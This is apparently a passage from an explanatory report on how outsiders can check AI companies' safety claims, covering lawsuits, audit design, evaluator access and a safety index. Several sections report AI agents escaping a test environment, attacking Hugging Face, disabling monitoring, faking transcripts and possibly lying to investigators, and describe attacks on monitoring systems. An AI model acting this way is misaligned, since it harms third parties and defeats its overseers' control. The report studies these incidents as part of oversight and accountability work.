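The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic cover safety incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC could use these documents to compare what each company told customers with what the company knew at the time. An investigation is not an accusation, and Myrow (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that such investigations can take years.

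### California v. OpenAI

The California case concerns OpenAI's experiments on its models, not what ChatGPT tells its users. It arose from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and others complained that the company had failed to confirm that its "purportedly isolated" test environment was isolated.

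California sued on November 16. The table lists the assurances the state attributes to OpenAI beside the facts the state alleges. Both come from the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| Alleged assurance | Alleged fact |
|---|---|
| OpenAI conducted experimental tests under strict control | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without the safeguards that its released models have |
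| Oversight was constant | For weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| The test environments were strong enough to keep models in | OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
| Appropriate safeguards applied throughout development | OpenAI broke its own policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient |

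IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If both numbers count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them to the public.

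OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents disobey. It also denies stonewalling the state's investigation. According to Myrow, OpenAI says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and hasn't found another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

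The other labs' problems are relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions, but they don't rebut the charge of deception. If OpenAI told people that it watched its tests constantly and it didn't, the statement was false no matter what happened at Anthropic. The complaint about being singled out may be premature, since TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that he was examining Anthropic too.

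OpenAI may have better defenses. The court will look at its exact words, and "we monitor our tests" is a much weaker promise than "nothing can get out". The court will also look at when OpenAI made each statement, because a description of the safeguards it added in August can't have misled anyone in June. And OpenAI could argue that customers choosing a chatbot didn't care how it ran its experiments.

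California's second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. It doesn't require anyone to have believed OpenAI's assurances, which suits the case because Hugging Face was attacked whether or not anyone there had read them. But a nuisance ruling alone would establish only that the testing was dangerous, not whether OpenAI misled people about it.

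California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, to take any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend almost entirely on how the court counts violations. With two named defendants and 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000. If the court counted a violation for each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion.

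No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of the states' suits by early December 2026.

### What SB 53 adds

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has also barred developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks either.

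The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. A false claim about ChatGPT's effect on teenagers would not count as a claim about catastrophic risk, even if many were hurt over a year, because the harm would not come from a single incident. A claim about how securely a developer tests its hacking agents might well count, even if the agents have never caused a catastrophe.

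California nevertheless named only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law on the first page of its complaint. The Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice, so the state can use it to enforce other laws. It also has advantages over SB 53, which excuses statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold.

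Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now faces a penalty. The developer can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

### The European rules on green claims

The European Union has more detailed rules for environmental claims. Its 2024 directive has applied since September 27, 2026. The directive does not mention AI, but most of its rules have an obvious counterpart in AI safety.

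| Environmental practice that the directive prohibits | A counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|
| Calling a product "eco-friendly" without explaining why or having recognized excellent performance | Calling a model "safe" and leaving it at that |
| Making a claim about a whole product that is true of one part | Calling a model safe after reducing only its biased answers |
| Displaying a sustainability label that no public authority or independent certification scheme stands behind | Displaying a "safety tested" badge that the developer designed |
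| Presenting something the law requires of everyone as a special merit | Boasting of a safety report that every large developer must publish |
| Promising future improvement without a public plan, measurable targets and an outside expert to check them | Promising a fifth of computing power to safety with no schedule |

The first four practices are illegal in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that they would mislead anyone. The last is illegal if it is likely to affect what consumers buy.

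A version of the directive for AI safety would spare courts much of the argument about puffery. A company that called its model "safe" would have to say on the same page what the model was safe from and how the company knew. But the first rule would be hard to copy in full, because AI has no equivalent of the EU Ecolabel, an official mark with published criteria that European companies can use to show excellent environmental performance. The directive is also too new for anyone to know whether it reduces greenwashing.

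### Would companies say less?

Strict rules might lead companies to disclose less. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that penalties for one-sided disclosure will silence some careful companies. Similarly, after the California ruling, Nike announced in 2003 that it wouldn't publish its corporate responsibility report for the previous year. The decision may have been partly a protest, since Nike wanted people to think the ruling was harmful. In 2005 it resumed reporting and released a list of more than 700 of its suppliers' factories, even though the ruling still stood.

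A related worry is that the companies that report the most are the easiest to sue. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's report that its agents could disable monitoring, and OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The figure of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI, and the state would have had less evidence against a developer that had kept no count.

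This objection is strong against punishing a company for the incidents it reports. It is weaker against punishing a false assurance, because OpenAI could have reported all 80 incidents without ever claiming that its tests were under strict control. But the two kinds of punishment are hard to separate in practice, because the best proof that an assurance was false is often the company's own later report. A court could reduce the penalty for a company that corrected its claim before it was forced to.

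Compulsory reporting would help more, because a company could no longer avoid a lawsuit by staying silent. SB 53 partly does this by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the penalties are at most $1 million, so a large developer might find it cheaper not to report an incident than to face a suit like California's.

### Courts that arrive late

The tobacco companies published their corrections 63 years after the Frank Statement. Nothing in the law required the long delay before the first lawsuit, and the AI cases have started much sooner. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A final judgment could still be years away, and OpenAI may have replaced the models in question many times by then.

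Florida is trying to shorten the wait by asking for its order before trial. It argues that a state enforcing its consumer protection law needs to show only that it is likely to win, not that the harm would be irreparable. But a judge who has heard only part of the evidence may get the facts wrong. A mistaken order to withdraw a particular advertisement would do little damage. Florida also wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without outside approval, and ordering that by mistake would do far more damage.

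Lawsuits can also inform the public before they end. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. In a separate case over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI asked a federal judge to keep the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on December 3 the judge ordered most of them into the public record. She let the parties withhold only a name and passages that could help someone make weapons. But if OpenAI settles with the states early, as Evolv did with the FTC, its internal documents may stay private unless the states insist on publishing them.

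## How outsiders can check a safety claim

Most people who hear a safety claim can't test it themselves, so they rely on someone who can. The company making the claim often chooses and pays that person.

### Who pays the checker

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was usually less than the cost of taking the required measurements, and some auditors evidently didn't take them. This happened even though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could be decertified by the regulator for cheating.

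Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In two regions, their two-year experiment included all 473 plants that had to hire a private auditor. They randomly assigned half the plants to a four-part reform.

1. The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
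2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditor's measurements. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of a re-check.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the plant was over it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform reduced false reports by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

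The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The chemical industry's Responsible Care auditors, by contrast, checked whether a company had a management system, and their results did not go to a regulator.

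Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI is harder to audit than a smokestack because evaluators can disagree about what to measure, whereas engineers testing a smokestack with the same instrument should get about the same reading.

The re-checks might still work well for AI, because a regulator would only need to repeat a few of the tests. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and each has a 20 percent chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

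### How the checks on AI companies compare

The table compares the reformed Gujarat audits with four ways of checking AI companies. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and is funded mainly by donations.

| Check | What the checker can see | Who pays | Who controls publication | Can anyone compel the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | The plant and its emissions | A central fund | The auditor reports to the regulator | Yes, the regulator can close the plant |
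| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Most internal systems | METR | METR, except for limited redactions | No |
| The outside investigation at OpenAI | Agents' messages and transcripts from a period OpenAI chose | METR | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | No |
| The AI Safety Index | Public documents and the companies' answers to a survey | The Future of Life Institute | The institute | No |
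| An employee who speaks out | Whatever the job involves | Nobody | The employee, at some legal risk | No |

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or Anthropic's model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

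Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. A reader who sees that "outside experts reviewed" a report needs to find out whether those experts could publish without the company's approval.

The right to publish was in dispute until shortly before the announcement. In September, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and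 OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. If the two people are right, the companies were offering evaluators less than they had promised publicly in September. METR's final terms are close to what Amodei promised.

The prospect of an outside reader had already made Anthropic search more thoroughly. Its search of 141,006 test runs had found the three break-ins by its own models that it disclosed in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered a fourth, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to re-read, so the company was relying on its own model to find its models' misbehavior.

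Six evaluators can read only a small part of what a company like Anthropic produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up, and that whatever they don't review will never appear in a press release. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but conceded that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it does depend on Anthropic for access.

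The team also can't check how Claude treats its users, since customer data is off limits. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a separate arrangement for such questions, which lets groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 with a tool that protects users' privacy.

Finally, a company can gain credibility merely by being associated with an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early attempt to prevent this, explained that METR had only tried out informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and didn't yet have formal arrangements that guaranteed it access.

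### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

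The investigators learned much that the public couldn't have found out otherwise. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents had also received impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* goes through the limits that the investigators reported. OpenAI paid them nothing, but it chose the period they could examine, which ended on July 13. On July 19 agents took over part of the system that OpenAI used to run its tests, and only OpenAI has investigated that. The investigators also had more than a thousand long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI models. The main one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident,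 and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had successfully faked parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also adjusted the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to The Indian Express, they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they wrote. Any investigator who needs an invitation will feel the same pressure, even if the company never mentions it.

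A month earlier, METR had listed the questions that a thorough investigation should answer, including whether the misbehavior came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought this could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted AI companies to allow the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, when it can subpoena evidence and the airline can't edit its conclusions.

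Outsiders can also attack a safeguard to see whether it works. In October, employees of METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. When a company says it monitors its agents constantly, attacking the monitoring system is a much better check than reading a description of it.

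### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from the outside, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and those for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparation for AI that could threaten humanity.

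| Company | Score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B– | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B– | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D– | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D– | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D– | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D– | F |

The letter grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score was 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven experts had graded it one step higher in every area, its score would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept the C+. The institute doesn't publish the individual grades, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. At least one of them, David Krueger, wants an indefinite halt to the development of more powerful AI. A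 strict panel will give every company low grades, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the letters.

The index mostly measures what companies do and disclose. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use, so a parent can't conclude from OpenAI's C and DeepSeek's F that ChatGPT gives teenagers better advice than DeepSeek does. The experts reviewed no evidence from after June 3, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July.

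Some of the index's specific findings are more useful than its grades. For example, the institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its models' risks. A legislator could ask OpenAI how often its leaders have used that power. The grades are easy to misuse. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that independent experts ranked it first for safety without mentioning the D+.

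### Audit laws and whistleblowers

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 for a public registry of AI auditors. Gujarat had compulsory audits and certified auditors long before the trial there, and 29 percent of the reports were still false. A law that requires audits but lets developers choose and pay the auditor will recreate the system that Duflo and colleagues found to be corrupt. Legislators could instead have developers pay into a common fund, let a public body assign the auditors, and have a sample of the tests repeated.

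A registry would help a hospital discover that a laboratory named in an advertisement doesn't exist. It would be less help in detecting a real laboratory that is lenient with its clients, unless someone compares auditors' reports with later re-checks and publishes the results.

Employees sometimes know about problems that an auditor wouldn't think to look for. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company who can investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection against retaliation covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't cover talking to a journalist. An engineer who discovers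 that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

Companies can also discourage criticism through contracts. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. When a reader has heard no complaints from a company's former employees, it helps to check whether their contracts allow them to criticize it.

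Employees can be wrong too. They may see only one team's work or hold a grudge, and they cannot reveal the results of tests the company never ran.

### Seven questions

A legislator, journalist or customer can examine a safety claim by asking seven questions.

1. What exactly is the company claiming? Rewrite the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. If you can't, it is puffery.
2. Compared with what? "Safer" may mean safer than last year's model, a competitor's model or an average person, and each needs different evidence.
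3. Whose evidence is it? Find out who ran the test, who chose and paid them, and whether they could have published a bad result.
4. What did the company leave out? Compare the new report with the previous one and look for tests that have disappeared. Check whether the people in the test resemble the people who will use the product.
5. What did the claim cost the company? If a careless company could have made the same claim just as cheaply, the claim tells you little.
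6. Who can contradict it? Someone needs both the facts and the freedom to publish them.
7. What happens if it is false? Look for a refund, a fine or a withdrawn product. If the claim is a promise, the five-point test for promises covers this in more detail.

A customer with only ten minutes should at least write down the claim and find out who ran the test behind it. A hospital buying a chatbot can also put the claim in the contract, so that it gets its money back if the chatbot makes more mistakes than the company said. A legislator can demand the company's documents.

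### The questions applied to Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model posed little danger of automating research. Developers worry that AI able to do research could speed up the creation of more powerful AI and leave people less time to notice problems.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* sets out the two steps in Anthropic's claim. Anthropic said that the model couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and inferred from this a very low risk that the model would automate any kind of research and development. The second step is weaker, because a model could make every researcher twice as fast without replacing any of them, and another company's research may be easier to automate than Anthropic's.

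An entry-level researcher is a sensible standard of comparison, but Anthropic had no good test of whether a model met it. Its models were already getting top marks on most of its automated tests, so those tests could no longer show that a model fell short. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, who know the job better than any outsider but work for the company that wanted to release the model.

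Anthropic's system card for the model reports that none of the 16 people surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools, though five had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because some had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. It reports that each had either been thinking of a different or easier standard, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The card mentions no similar conversations with the other 11. A few of them may have misunderstood the question too, but in the opposite direction, and nobody would have corrected them.

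The conclusion allowed Anthropic to release the model without stricter precautions, so a careless company would have been glad to reach it too. But Anthropic let METR examine the reasoning, which a careless company would be less likely to do, and METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. METR published its review on May 8, about three months after the release, which was too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model in February.

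If the claim were false, Anthropic would probably suffer only embarrassment, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith and "very low" is a matter of judgment.

I would not call this safety-washing, because Anthropic told readers how small the survey was and that five people had changed their answers. But "very low" was still too strong. The evidence supported something closer to "our tests can no longer rule this out, but none of the 16 colleagues we asked thinks the model can do it yet".

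### How far to change your mind

Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a company is careful. It then signs a safety pledge that 90 percent of careful companies and 80 percent of careless ones would sign. Out of 200 companies, half of them careful, 90 careful ones and 80 careless ones would sign, so the chance that this one is careful rises to 90/170, or about 53 percent.

An audit that 80 percent of careful companies and 20 percent of careless ones would pass is much better evidence. Now 80 careful companies and 20 careless ones pass, so a pass should raise your belief to 80 percent. The general rule is

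odds after = odds before × (share of careful companies that would do it ÷ share of careless companies that would do it).

The ratio is 1.125 for the pledge and 4 for the audit. The table adds some other cases, all starting from 50 percent.

| What the company does | Careful companies that would | Careless companies that would | Belief that it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 90% | 80% | 53% |
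| Refuses the pledge | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Passes the strict audit | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Fails the strict audit | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Passes an audit by a lenient firm it chose | 95% | 80% | 54% |

An outsider learns far more from a company's refusal to sign the pledge than from its signature, because nearly every company signs. The lenient audit is hardly more informative than the pledge, even though a company could describe it in the same words as the stricter audit.

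Ten pledges may also be little better evidence than one, because a careless company that is willing to sign one is usually willing to sign the other nine. Signing all ten would raise your belief to 76 percent only if the pledges were independent evidence.

When an AI company points to something it did as evidence of safety, outsiders can ask what percentage of careless companies would have done the same. Nobody knows the real figure, so they have to guess. It helps to guess before learning which company it was, because people tend to make excuses for a company they like.

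Distrusting every claim is also a mistake. If customers ignore even strict audits, honest companies have no reason to pay for them, as in the market for lemons. Distrustful customers can also punish careful companies for reporting incidents. Suppose 60 percent of careful companies report a safety incident in a given year, because they look for incidents and admit them, compared with 30 percent of careless ones. If you thought a company was equally likely to be careful or careless, a report should raise your estimate that it is careful from 50 to 67 percent, even though the incident itself is bad news.

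Someone who dismisses every safety claim still has to choose between products. A person who learned from Tesla's crash figures to ignore all crash figures would also ignore Waymo's, which are better supported, and might choose a human driver who is more likely to crash.
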